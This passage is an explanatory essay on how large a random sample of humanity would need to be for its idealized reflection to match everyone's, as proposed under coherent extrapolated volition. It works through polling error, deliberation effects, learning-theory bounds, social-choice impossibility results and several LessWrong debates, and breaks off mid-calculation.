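# How large a random sample of humanity must be for its reflection to match everyone's

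## What it means for a sample to stand in for humanity's reflection

Idealized deliberation is the reflection people would carry out if they had full information, ample time and good reasoning. Philosophers use the idea to distinguish what a person would want after consideration from what she asks for today. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that designers have a very powerful AI work out what people would conclude after such reflection and act on that conclusion, instead of giving it a list of values. Running the reflection on all eight billion people alive, whether real or modelled, may be impossible, in which case a random sample could take their place. How large the sample must be depends on what its conclusion is supposed to match, which is not obvious.

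The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI should do what humans would want, where they would agree, if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described it as what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". In his simplest illustration, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine what your friend would want if she knew what you know about the refrigerator.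 You can change the imagined friend further, for example by letting her consider more arguments or giving her better self-knowledge and self-control. The values she would end up with are her extrapolated values.

"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, after reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips (the standard example of an AI pursuing a pointless goal), but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The population includes all living humans, even small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but excludes the dead and other animals. Arbital defends this boundary mainly because it is simple and people could accept it without fighting over it, and adds that the extrapolated living could still choose to extend consideration to anyone outside it. The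 boundary is convenient for sampling because it gives a definite population to draw from.

The main reason to use a sample is that it requires less modelling. Yudkowsky had in mind a model of each person's mind detailed enough to approximate how their opinions would change if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty years to grow up. Doing this for eight billion people would be a lot of work, and the LessWrong forum post *Why AGI is extremely likely to come before FAI* (artificial general intelligence and "friendly" AI) is part of a discussion of whether a small sample would be enough. Yudkowsky also allowed for shortcuts. He thought an AI might predict some wishes of humankind as a "statistical aggregate" much more reliably than it could predict any one person.

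With real people, the obstacle is logistics. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes the problem for the United States as scaling up from 500 people to 300 million. Most actual panels are far smaller. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median of 40 participants in the OECD's database of such panels.

### Reflecting alone or reflecting together

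The sample is meant to estimate the population verdict, which is what all of humanity would conclude under the chosen procedure. This verdict could be either of two quite different things.

Suppose first that each of the eight billion people reflects alone. Each person learns the facts, thinks for as long as it takes and gives an answer, and someone then combines the answers. The result might be that 64% of humanity would endorse some proposal. Each person's answer stays the same whoever else is in the sample. An opinion poll has the same structure, except that a pollster can get people's answers just by asking them.

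Alternatively humanity deliberates together. This is what Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together requires. He did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because real people influence one another and partly because he thought social forces contribute to niceness. But now what a person concludes depends on whom she talked to, and she has no settled answer for a pollster to collect before the talking starts. (Neither version amounts to giving each person her own separate wish. Yudkowsky considered that arrangement and rejected it as a starting point, on the ground that a collective process could later choose it, while individual wishes could never rewrite the rules back the other way.)

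People who study citizens' panels have a standard that resembles the joint version. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, a mathematical study of choosing decision-makers by lot, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist James Fishkin in holding that an assembly's decision should approximate what would emerge if the entire population deliberated. In Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample discusses an issue and organisers then record its opinions. In a 1991 book quoted by Democracy Journal, he presented such a poll as a model of "what the public would think if it had a more adequate chance" to weigh the matter. Read literally, that wording is compatible with each person thinking alone.

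Spada and Peixoto distinguish two kinds of representativeness. Input representativeness is how well the panel's opinions mirror the population's before anyone talks. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's final decision matches what the population would decide after a similar process. Researchers can use a survey to check input representativeness, but they can't check output representativeness directly, because its benchmark is an ideal and nobody has ever watched a whole population deliberate under the required conditions.

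They also report the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that once participants change their minds, their decision no longer represents the people outside the panel. This seems right if the panel is meant to represent present opinion. The objection is much weaker against Fishkin's standard or CEV, which target reflected opinion, and there it would be somewhat suspicious if a panel never changed its mind. Whether people outside the panel have any reason to accept its result is a separate question that can't be settled by choosing a sample size.

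### Where the panel's verdict can go wrong

The panel is the group of randomly drawn people, real or simulated, who deliberate in everyone's place. Its verdict can differ from the population verdict for several reasons, and adding people affects these sources of error very differently.

Sampling error is the difference between a sample's answer and the whole group's that comes from who happened to be picked. Suppose a teacher asks five pupils from a class of thirty what the class wants for lunch, and by chance picks three of its four vegetarians. The teacher will order the wrong food even though every pupil answered honestly.

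Process variation is the difference that would remain if the same people, or equally representative ones, deliberated again. A family might choose the seaside for its holiday one evening but the mountains on another, because a different person spoke first. Yudkowsky calls a related idea "spread". For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to compute. He also applied the idea to humanity, and allowed that there may be no definite answer, even in principle, to what humanity wants. In that case, the population verdict is a range of possible outcomes, and a panel can at most reach a typical one.

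Model bias arises only with simulated people. It is the error they all share because the simulator misrepresents humans. A larger sample doesn't reduce it, just as weighing more people doesn't correct a scale that reads two kilos heavy. Yudkowsky worried that if ethics forbids simulations so detailed that they become conscious, the cruder ones that remain might be systematically wrong.

A larger panel reliably shrinks only the sampling error. Fortunately that is also the part for which there is an exact theory.

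### How large the sampling error is

Take the simplest case, where people reflect alone on a yes-or-no question. Let *p* be the share of humanity that would end up at yes. Draw *n* people at random, suppose that their reflection goes perfectly, and count the yeses. The share in the sample will miss *p* by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

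The formula can be derived by scoring each person 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the average score is *p*, the variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over *n* people has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* gives the share who said yes and divides the variance by *n*², leaving *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Taking the square root returns this to the same scale as the share.

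In about 95 of every 100 random draws, the sample's share is within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Pollsters call this distance the 95% margin of error. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is:

| People drawn | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | about 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 1 point |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many people, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The margin is largest when people are evenly split. If 90% of people would agree after reflection, it is two-fifths smaller, which is one reason it matters so much whether reflection brings people together.

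The median panel, with 40 members, does badly by this measure. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of a population favours a policy, a random 40 people will show support anywhere between 45% and 75%, so it would not be unusual for most of the panel to oppose it. They put the margin of error for about 370 people at 5 percentage points and doubt that even this is always enough, because they see how much error to accept as a political choice.

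Yudkowsky gave an example of the accuracy he thought might suffice for a first round of CEV, which was 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He was describing an AI's confidence in its approximation of all humankind and did not propose a sample. A random sample would need roughly 2,650 people to give the same precision, using the formula with a multiplier of 2.58 for 99% confidence instead of 1.96. That is a tiny fraction of eight billion, but it assumes that somebody can extrapolate each of the 2,650 without error.

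The sample must be larger if the verdict depends on how strongly people want things, and not only on how many want them. Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense takes strength into account, and he wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. As an invented example, give each of the 60% a score of +1, each of the 10% a score of −10, and everyone else zero. The population average is −0.4, so the minority prevails. A random panel of 100 will contain ten members of that minority on average, but sometimes it will contain only five or six, and the sign flips in about one panel in ten. A headcount of the same 100 people, 60 against 10, would almost never give the wrong result. With 1,000 people, the weighted verdict becomes reliable too. In general, the standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*, and a few people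 with very strong preferences increase the standard deviation.

None of these formulas mentions the size of the population, which surprises many people. It does enter, but only through a small adjustment. Sampling without picking anyone twice uses up part of the population, and the part already examined contributes no uncertainty. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by

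√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

where *N* is the number of people in the population. If the sample is everybody, the factor is zero and so is the sampling error. If the sample is a sliver of the population, the factor is so close to 1 that it hardly matters how thin the sliver is. For a margin of 1 point at an even split, a town of 10,000 needs a sample of about 4,900. A country of 8 million needs 9,593, and a world of 8 billion needs 9,604, which is eleven people more for a population a thousand times the size. A cook who has stirred the soup well learns as much from one spoonful out of a cauldron as from one out of a saucepan.

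Brustle and colleagues prove a more general version of the point. They assign each person a number between 0 and 1, such as how bad she would find some outcome, and ask how large a panel must be for those numbers to be distributed on it much as they are in the population. The sufficient size depends on how close the match should be and how certain one wants to be of getting it, but not on the size of the population. It grows, but only logarithmically, with the number of things the panel must match at once. They also show that a draw without repeats tracks the population, on average, at least as well as one with repeats, so ignoring the correction, if anything, overstates the panel size needed.

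These figures assume a true random draw, in which every living person has the same chance of being selected and everyone selected takes part. If some people decline or are missing from every list, the result can be off by more than the margin of error, and a larger sample drawn the same way will be off by just as much.

### What changes when the panel talks

When a panel reaches a verdict together, the formulas describe only its members' views before they deliberate, because their answers stop being independent once they interact. One persuasive speaker may change thirty people's minds, and those changes carry much less information than thirty independent ones would.

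Spada and Peixoto suggest thinking of a panel as one group in a trial that assigns whole groups to a treatment. The treatment is deliberation, and each group responds a little differently for reasons specific to that group. Enlarging a single panel makes it more representative of the population before deliberation, but averaging out these group differences requires several panels.

Suppose that panels with identical membership would still differ in their final level of support by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one panel of 1,000, the sampling error of 1.6 points and the process variation of 5 points combine (as the square root of the sum of their squares) to 5.2 points. Raising the panel to 10,000 people reduces the total only to about 5.0. If the original 1,000 are instead split at random into ten separate panels of 100, each panel has a total error of about 7 points,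 but the average of the ten has an error of only 2.2.

The example assumes that big panels are as erratic as small ones, and they may not be. Spada and Peixoto say that using more groups is usually better than using larger ones, unless all the groups would reach very similar results anyway. They leave open whether a simple process with a very large sample meets that exception. They also note that averaging is easy when every panel ranks the same fixed list of options but hard when each panel writes its own options. To their knowledge, nobody had yet drawn several independent panels from one large representative sample and run them in parallel, as they recommend.

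What the average of many panels estimates depends on how humanity would deliberate. Eight billion people cannot hold one conversation. If they deliberated in separate groups of 100, the population verdict would be the average over some 80 million groups, and a random sample of groups would estimate it in the ordinary way, with *n* as the number of groups sampled. But if everyone really deliberated together, arguments would spread from person to person, and the size of the population would matter a great deal, unlike in the polling formulas. Suppose one person in a million has noticed a decisive consideration that everyone else has missed. Humanity contains about 8,000 such people, and given time their argument could reach everybody. A random panel of 1,000 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them.

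A panel might miss a rare insight, and how much that matters depends on how idealized the deliberation is. In Arbital's version of CEV, each extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments, so a panel of 1,000 would have the insight as surely as the whole world would. A panel of real people has only what its members bring and what the organisers give them. The less the procedure supplies from outside, the more the panel's verdict can differ from the one humanity would reach together, even if the panel is perfectly representative when it first meets.

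## The proposal to extrapolate only a random sample of people

In the LessWrong post mentioned above, its author suggested extrapolating only a random subset of humanity, at least initially, to save computation. The author argued that some other kind of advanced AI would probably arrive before a "friendly" one, partly because extrapolating every human mind takes so much computation. Shortcuts might bring the requirement for one mind below 10¹⁷ calculations per second, the author allowed, but it was unlikely to be small. At 10¹⁷ each, eight billion minds running at once need 8 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, while 1,000 minds need 10²⁰. Sampling would give a poorer estimate of humanity's utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is.

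The post also discussed letting the AI follow some fixed goal until it had enough computing power to extrapolate everyone. Someone would then have to ensure that the AI stayed safe at each step of its growth, and the author suspected that proving this would also take a lot of resources. If a sample is accurate enough, there is less need for this interim goal.

### Does the error fall with the square root of the sample?

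A commenter called Manfred thought the loss of accuracy would be modest. In his view, an AI running CEV has to work out the abstract algorithm that "coherent extrapolated volition" refers to, and people's brains are evidence about that algorithm, so the AI doesn't have to simulate everyone. As in random sampling, he said, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of people examined.

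Another commenter found this too optimistic. The square-root law is typical of problems with a fixed number of unknowns. If the AI has no initial bound on the size of the algorithm it is learning, it has to do nonparametric inference, in which the number of unknowns can grow with the data. Errors then tend to shrink more slowly, and some standard methods never reach the right answer, however much data they use.

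Suppose an AI is estimating what share of their income people would, after reflection, give to strangers. If it needs only the average, the square-root law applies, and halving the error takes four times as many people. But it might instead need a rule that predicts each person's answer from eight facts about them, such as their age and wealth. If it can assume only that similar people give similar answers, then by a standard result in statistics, the error of even the best method can shrink as slowly as *n* to the power −1/10, so halving it can take 1,024 times as many people. The error shrinks so slowly because few people in any sample resemble a given person in all eight respects.

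So Manfred is right about any single question named in advance. The error in the average answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, however complicated people's minds are. A more complicated mind takes more computation to extrapolate, but it doesn't by itself require a larger sample. The objection applies when the AI has to learn a general rule and then use it on questions the sample was never asked.

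The critic later reversed his argument. He reasoned that if the error falls slowly, each extra person improves the result less, so stopping at a small sample loses even less. He added that if the method never reaches the right answer, extra people may not improve the result at all.

This doesn't work as a defence of accuracy. If the error is 1 when the AI has examined one person, then after 1,000 people it is 0.03 at the square-root rate and 0.50 at the slow rate from the example. Doubling the sample cuts the smaller error by 29% and the larger one by only 7%, which seems to be what the critic had in mind. But the larger error is still 0.47 after doubling. In absolute terms, doubling removes more error at the slow rate, because there is so much more left. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 100 people at the square-root rate and ten billion at the slow rate, which is more people than there are.

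A small sample may still be sensible if extrapolating each person takes a lot of resources, but the designers would then be stopping before they have a good estimate. If the method would never reach the right answer, 1,000 people are as good as eight billion only because both give the wrong result, and the designers should look for another method.

### Learning what everyone shares

Manfred admitted that he had been playing "pretty fast and loose". A standard deviation doesn't mean much when the thing to be learned is an algorithm, and there might not even be a final answer, since adding another special case could perhaps always make people happier. He still expected the properties of the output to converge. He thought an AI would probably learn the human universals almost at once and could treat the differences between people as corrections to one big, complicated model of humans. He said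 he had no idea what rate of convergence this implied.

The suggestion is plausible, up to a point, for values that everyone shares. One person isn't enough to identify them, but a few hundred people nearly are. If a fraction *q* of humanity lacks some value, a random sample of *n* people includes none of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. So if all 300 people in a sample share a value, the AI can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of humanity lack it. Ruling out a minority of one in a million with the same confidence takes a sample of about three million.

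The perturbations can decide a verdict even when they are small compared with the whole model. People who all value safety and freedom, for example, may disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. The values they share don't favour either side, so the verdict depends on their differences. Shared values, such as not wanting to die in a fire, are easy to learn, but CEV isn't needed to settle questions that they already answer.

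Another participant similarly argued that even a human-level intelligence could work out from prior knowledge that extrapolated humanity would tell the AI not to kill everyone and use their atoms for computing power. The critic replied that an AI can't jump to such a conclusion without looking at data and drawing inferences. Both seem right, because the data for this inference already exist. An AI that has read human history and psychology needs a sample only for questions those sources don't answer.

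### How many people are needed to choose between rules

Manfred's worry about endless special cases resembles a familiar problem in learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general conclusions from samples. If 1,000 rules answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and each is checked against ten answers from the sample, there is a 62% chance that at least one rule gets all ten right. If one does, a designer who picks the best performer will think he has found a perfect rule, though it is only guessing. Choosing a rule because it fits the accidents of a sample is called overfitting. With 1,000 answers, the best rule agrees with only about 55% of them, so the designer is much less likely to be fooled.

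The sample therefore has to be large enough to score every candidate rule accurately at the same time. Suppose that there is a list C of candidate rules, and that |C| is the number of rules on it. Each person gives each rule a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of questions on which the rule agrees with her reflected judgment. For one rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far averages stray) puts the probability that the sample average misses the population average by more than ε at no more than

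2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For the whole list, the probability of a bad miss is therefore at most 2|C| exp(−2*n*ε²). If the designers will accept a probability δ of failure, they can set this expression equal to δ and solve for *n*, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, every rule's score will be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence when the sample has roughly this many people:

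| Candidate rules | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 740 |
| 2 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 3,500 |
| 1 trillion | 6,300 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (all combinations of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions) | 14,600 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (the same for 1,000 questions) | 139,000 |

The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so going from two rules to a million only quadruples it. But each further yes-or-no question that the rules can settle freely doubles the number of rules, which adds about 139 people to the sample.

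These sample sizes are sufficient but often larger than necessary. For a single rule, the ordinary polling formula gives about 385 people and this bound gives 740, because the bound must hold for any distribution of scores and for samples of any size. The bound also overstates the sample needed when the rules are similar, because the sample's errors on them tend to occur together.

Even if every score is accurate to within ε, the rule that does best in the sample can be up to 2ε worse than the best rule on the list, because its score might be ε too high and the best rule's score ε too low. In the table, this gap can be as large as 10 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes four times as many people, about 3,500 for two rules and 14,000 for a million.

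The guarantee also requires the designers to fix the list before they see the sample. If they write a rule to fit the sample's answers, the formula doesn't cover it, because the rule wasn't on the list.

The critic was not quite right that the AI must start with a bound on the algorithm's size. It can instead divide the permitted failure probability unequally, and give a rule that takes *L* bits to write down a share of δ × 2⁻ᴸ. (With a suitable code, these shares add up to no more than δ.) Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees the score of an *L*-bit rule when

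*n* ≥ (*L* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

So the AI can consider rules of any length, as long as it requires more evidence for longer ones. The number of people it needs depends on the length of the right rule, which isn't known at the start. At the same 5-point accuracy, a rule of 1,000 bits requires 139,000 people. A rule of one megabyte, roughly a million characters of plain text, requires 1.1 billion, at which point the AI might as well extrapolate everybody.

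That last figure is a worst-case guarantee, and learners often do much better. It also assumes that the AI starts out knowing nothing about people. If the AI already has Manfred's big model of the human universals, it only has to describe how the right rule departs from that model, which may take far fewer bits and therefore a smaller sample. His suggestion makes most sense when read this way, but nobody knows how much the AI would still have to learn.

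### Qiu's framework and the VC dimension

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) deals with the case where there are infinitely many rules, so counting them doesn't help. It presents a theory of collective decisions in which both the people and the issues are too numerous to examine one by one. Its examples include juries, legislatures, company boards and the training of language models on human preferences.

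In Qiu's model, the sample consists of pairs of a person and an issue. Someone draws an issue at random, with more important issues more likely to be drawn, and records one random person's preference on it. From these pairs, a mechanism has to answer every issue, including those that were never drawn. It has to choose its combination of answers from a limited candidate space. For a national government, this space might contain the sets of construction projects that are compatible with one another. For a language model, it contains the behaviour that training can produce.

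When every issue is a yes-or-no question, the population utility of a candidate is the probability that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Its sample utility is the share of the sampled pairs with which it agrees. Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ these two numbers are within ε of each other for every candidate in the space, provided that the number of pairs |S| satisfies

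|S| ≥ (*c*/ε²) × VC × (log VC + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here *c* is an unspecified constant, so the formula shows how the sample must grow but not how many people it must include. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate space is. It is the largest number of issues for which the space contains every possible combination of answers.

Suppose each issue asks whether rich countries should give at least a certain percentage of their income to poor ones, with a different percentage each time. Each candidate answers yes up to a single cutoff and no above it. On any one issue, such as 5%, some candidates answer yes and others no, so the space contains every combination for one issue. With two issues, such as 1% and 5%, no candidate can answer no to 1% and yes to 5%, so one of the four combinations is missing. The same is true of any other pair of percentages,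 so the VC dimension is 1, although there are infinitely many possible cutoffs.

At the other extreme, a candidate may answer each issue independently. The space contains every combination of answers, and the VC dimension equals the number of issues. If there are infinitely many issues, the VC dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no sufficient sample size. A mechanism can then agree with every recorded preference while answering at random everywhere else, provided that the recorded preferences don't contradict one another. The critic's objection is strongest here. Qiu compares this case to an election in which candidates can tailor their messages finely enough to fit a few flagship issues, so voters have to watch more debates to find out who really agrees with them.

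For yes-or-no issues, the mechanism can choose the candidate that agrees with the most pairs, a rule Qiu calls majority vote. Given enough pairs, the chosen candidate's utility is within 2ε of the best available, for the same reason as with a finite list.

When people rank more than two outcomes, the mechanism instead scores each candidate on how well it matches each recorded ranking. If there are finitely many issues, each with *N* outcomes, the sample only needs to grow in proportion to the number of issues times *N* log *N*, which is again the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 100 issues with five outcomes each, the finite formula above gives a sample of about 96,000 people for 5-point accuracy. Qiu notes that the requirement can be lower when the issues are related, because people's views on one issue then limit how a sensible candidate can rank the outcomes of another.

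The theorem treats the pairs as independent, which fits 3,500 people answering one question each. If 35 people answer 100 questions each, there are just as many pairs, but they aren't independent, because each person's general outlook affects all her answers, and the sample contains only 35 outlooks. For extrapolation, it would be odd to model a person's whole reflection and then ask her only one question. The finite formula allows many questions per person, because a person's score can average over any number of them. Its *n* is still the number of people, and extra questions can't substitute for more people.

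### Disagreements that a larger sample can't settle

These guarantees ensure that the panel's choice will score almost as well as the best choice for the population. They don't establish which way of scoring is right, which becomes a serious problem with three or more outcomes. Suppose that, after reflection, a third of humanity would rank three futures in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A large sample will reliably reveal this cycle, though a small one might miss it by chance.

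Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Qiu carries the result over to samples, with conditions that need to hold only with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows:

- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the mechanism shouldn't choose a ranking that differs from an available alternative only in reversing the two.
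- How the mechanism ranks two outcomes should depend only on how people rank those two, and not on their views about a third.
- Unless the population is exactly split between two outcomes, the mechanism should settle on one order for them.

No mechanism meets all three conditions for every population if there are at least three outcomes and any combination of rankings is possible. Arrow also had to rule out dictators, but that isn't a separate requirement here because people are interchangeable in the sample.

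Qiu shows that restricting the candidate space sometimes avoids this problem, and gives an example with a jury. One defendant stole $5,000 in a burglary and another stole $50,000, and the jury thinks it unfair to punish the first more harshly. Changing the first defendant's sentence from prison to community service never violates this constraint, but changing it back might. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes privileged if switching to it, with everything else unchanged, never takes the mechanism outside the candidate space. For the first burglar, community service before prison is privileged, and so is acquittal before community service. A third defendant committed an unrelated fraud, and the jury can rank his sentences in any order, so every order is privileged and the privileged orders can form a cycle.

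If any issue has such a circle of three or more outcomes, it is again impossible for a mechanism to meet all the conditions. Qiu proves that a mechanism can meet them in at least one candidate space where no issue has such a circle, but leaves open whether this holds for every such space.

For CEV, someone has to choose how to combine people's values before it makes sense to ask how large the sample must be. Two panels of a million people can reach different verdicts from the same rankings because they score them differently. Extrapolating all eight billion people would not resolve this disagreement.

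### Why include everyone, if a sample would do?

Arbital's reasons for extrapolating every living person are mostly about fairness and agreement. The entry compares CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, and both would dislike a compromise, but they might agree to let the AI work out the answer by a method they both accept. Similarly, Alice can't expect Carol and Dennis to support an AI that follows her extrapolated values instead of Bob's unless hers are closer to their own, and at that point they might as well include everybody. Arbital's reasons for including people with no power to object, such as young children, are that they will live in the resulting future and that their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them.

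One comment on the entry disputes that giving every living person equal weight is an obvious point of agreement. Someone rich might propose weights based on present influence, and someone old-fashioned might want to count all the humans who ever lived. Equal weights also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they seem unlikely to keep those people from defecting.

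A fair lottery meets some of the aims in Arbital's account of CEV. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so Alice has no more reason than Bob to expect the draw to favour her. But with a sample of 3,500, that chance is about one in 2.3 million. A community of 800,000 people, or one in ten thousand of humanity, would have no member in the sample about 70% of the time. This would barely reduce the sample's average accuracy, but the error would fall on the people left out. Another of the aims is that a small group with strong convictions, such as animal-rights activists, should be able to rely on CEV without having to seize control of it, and a group that expects to have no member in the sample can't do that.

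The LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (2011) proposed starting from the minds of Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, rather than a random sample. It argued that recording seven billion brains might be economically impossible even if recording one were easy, and that some people would refuse. The author also expected laureates to be kinder than average and similar enough to one another for their wishes to give a clear signal. The post rejected using a single person as too risky because that person might be a psychopath.

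One reply said that a lottery would solve most of the practical problems, and warned against relying on a group of similar people "with unusually large egos". Another pointed out that laureates differ from others mostly in intelligence, which CEV is supposed to supply anyway. The author answered that someone would still have to count everyone and make them comply with a lottery, and suggested drawing from volunteers or mixing distinguished people with random ones. He also doubted that including everyone protects any particular person. If one person's objection can change the output, the AI may find almost nothing it is allowed to do, but if her objection can't change it, including her guarantees her little.

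This last point is a good one, and it applies to a random sample too. The argument from similarity is weaker. Similar people give a more precise average for a given sample size, but only for people like them, and extrapolating more laureates won't bring that average closer to humanity's average. Volunteers raise the same problem, since people who apply to shape the future may not want what everyone else wants.

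In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that CEV doesn't need even a representative sample. If CEV works at all, he said, the extrapolated values of a small group, such as the AI's developers, will include respect for everyone else, and starting from a small group seemed to him safer and more reliable. His opponent also preferred a small trusted team but found the argument inconsistent, because if the developers' reflected values were so close to humanity's, using them would be no safer than using everyone's. The opponent added that a few people's respect for others might protect those others much less than an equal say would. The commenter expected nearly everyone to agree, after reflection, on not interfering with one another. His opponent replied that tens of percent of people alive today don't believe in that, including many who want to convert others by force, and asked why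 anyone should expect reflection to change their minds.

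## How agreement or disagreement after reflection changes the sample needed

Whether a few people's reflected values could stand in for everyone's depends on how much people still differ after reflection. Three hypothetical populations show how much this matters. Nobody knows which of them humanity would most resemble after idealized deliberation, and it may resemble different ones on different questions.

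### Three model populations

In the simplest population, everyone would reach the same answer after reflection. A random sample of one person is then enough, because anyone chosen would give that answer. But the designers can't tell from one person's answer whether everyone else would agree.

Now suppose that reflection leads people to one of two stable end points. For example, 60% of humanity would want people to stay roughly as they are, and 40% would want to remake themselves completely. One randomly chosen person would give the minority's answer 40% of the time, so a panel has to be big enough to show which side is larger.

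Let *p* be the share of the population on the larger side. In all but the smallest samples, the share among *n* random people roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, centred on *p* and with the usual standard error for a poll. The sample picks the wrong side if its share falls below one half. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre 5% of the time, so for a 95% chance of finding the majority, the distance from *p* to one half must be at least that long:

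*p* − ½ ≥ 1.645 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ 2.71 *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)²

For a 60/40 split, this is 2.71 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65 people. For a 51/49 split, the top of the fraction barely changes but the bottom is a hundred times smaller, so the sample needed is about 6,800. With a 51/49 split, a sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 points, and the majority is only 1 point, or a fifth of a standard error, above one half. By the normal approximation, the sample would put the majority below one half about 42% of the time.

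| Split | People who find the majority with 95% probability | Chance that 100 people get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 9 | almost none |
| 60/40 | 65 | 2% |
| 55/45 | 270 | 16% |
| 51/49 | 6,800 | 42% |
| 50.1/49.9 | 680,000 | 49% |

With more than two end points, the hard part is usually telling the two largest apart. If the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, it takes about 810 people to find the largest with the same confidence. If the verdict is a compromise that reflects each end point's share, the panel has to estimate the shares themselves rather than find the largest, and the ordinary polling margins apply.

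In the last population, no two people reach the same answer after reflection. Suppose the question is what percentage of the galaxies within reach people should leave untouched, and that humanity's answers after reflection have a standard deviation σ of 20 points. The average of *n* answers has a standard error of σ/√*n*, which is 2 points for 100 people and half a point for 1,600.

A verdict on the whole future would contain many such numbers, each with its own standard error, σ/√*n*. The most divisive one determines the sample size, because doubling σ quadruples the number of people needed for a given precision. The sample needed to get many numbers right at once grows slowly as numbers are added, as it does with long lists of candidate rules. To be 95% sure that all of 100 equally divisive averages are within some margin, the designers must allow for 3.48 standard errors instead of the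 1.96 for a single average, which takes about three times as many people.

People may also question the need for such precision. In this population, a typical person's own answer is about 20 points from humanity's average, so a panel that misses that average by 2 points would suit them about as well as one that matched it exactly.

### When a wrong answer costs little

A near-tie takes the largest sample to resolve, but it can also be the cheapest question to get wrong. Suppose everyone gets 1 if the verdict goes her way and 0 if it doesn't. At 51/49, siding with the majority gives people 0.51 on average and siding with the minority gives them 0.49, so a wrong verdict costs 0.02 per person. At 60/40 it costs ten times as much. Multiplying this cost by the chance of a wrong verdict gives the loss to expect from a panel of 100:

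| Split | Chance of a wrong verdict | Cost per person if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 42% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 54/46 | 21% | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 60/40 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The worst case for this panel is a split of about 54/46, where the majority is small enough that the panel could easily miss it and large enough that the mistake would matter. For a panel of any size, the expected loss at the worst split is about 0.17/√*n*. With 1,000 people, the expected loss is therefore at most about 0.005, or half a percent of what each person has at stake. So designers who care about the average outcome don't need 6,800 people just because the question might be close.

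The argument relies on everyone having the same amount at stake. If losing would ruin the 51% and winning would only mildly please the 49%, a wrong verdict would be a disaster, and a headcount of 100 people would produce one 42% of the time. In that case the panel should also record how much people care and weigh their answers accordingly, and the question would no longer be close.

Even when the stakes are equal, many people can be disappointed though the average loss is small. If eight billion people split 51/49, wrongly choosing the minority's view disappoints about 4.1 billion people and pleases 3.9 billion. A town that makes this kind of mistake can vote again, but an AI's decision about the whole future may be irreversible. And if one side is right regardless of what anyone thinks, we can't infer from a close split how bad it would be to choose the other.

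### A few people with a great deal to lose

The sample size needed also depends on how intensely people want things, since a CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote" (Arbital). Intensity has the largest effect when the people who care most are rare, so its effect can be larger than in the earlier example of a strong-willed 10%.

Suppose that 99% of humanity would gain 0.5 from some plan and 1% would lose 100. For every 100 people, the gains come to 99 × 0.5 = 49.5 and the loss is 100, so the total is −50.5 and the plan should fail. In a sample of *n* people with *k* losers, the total is

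0.5(*n* − *k*) − 100*k* = 0.5*n* − 100.5*k*

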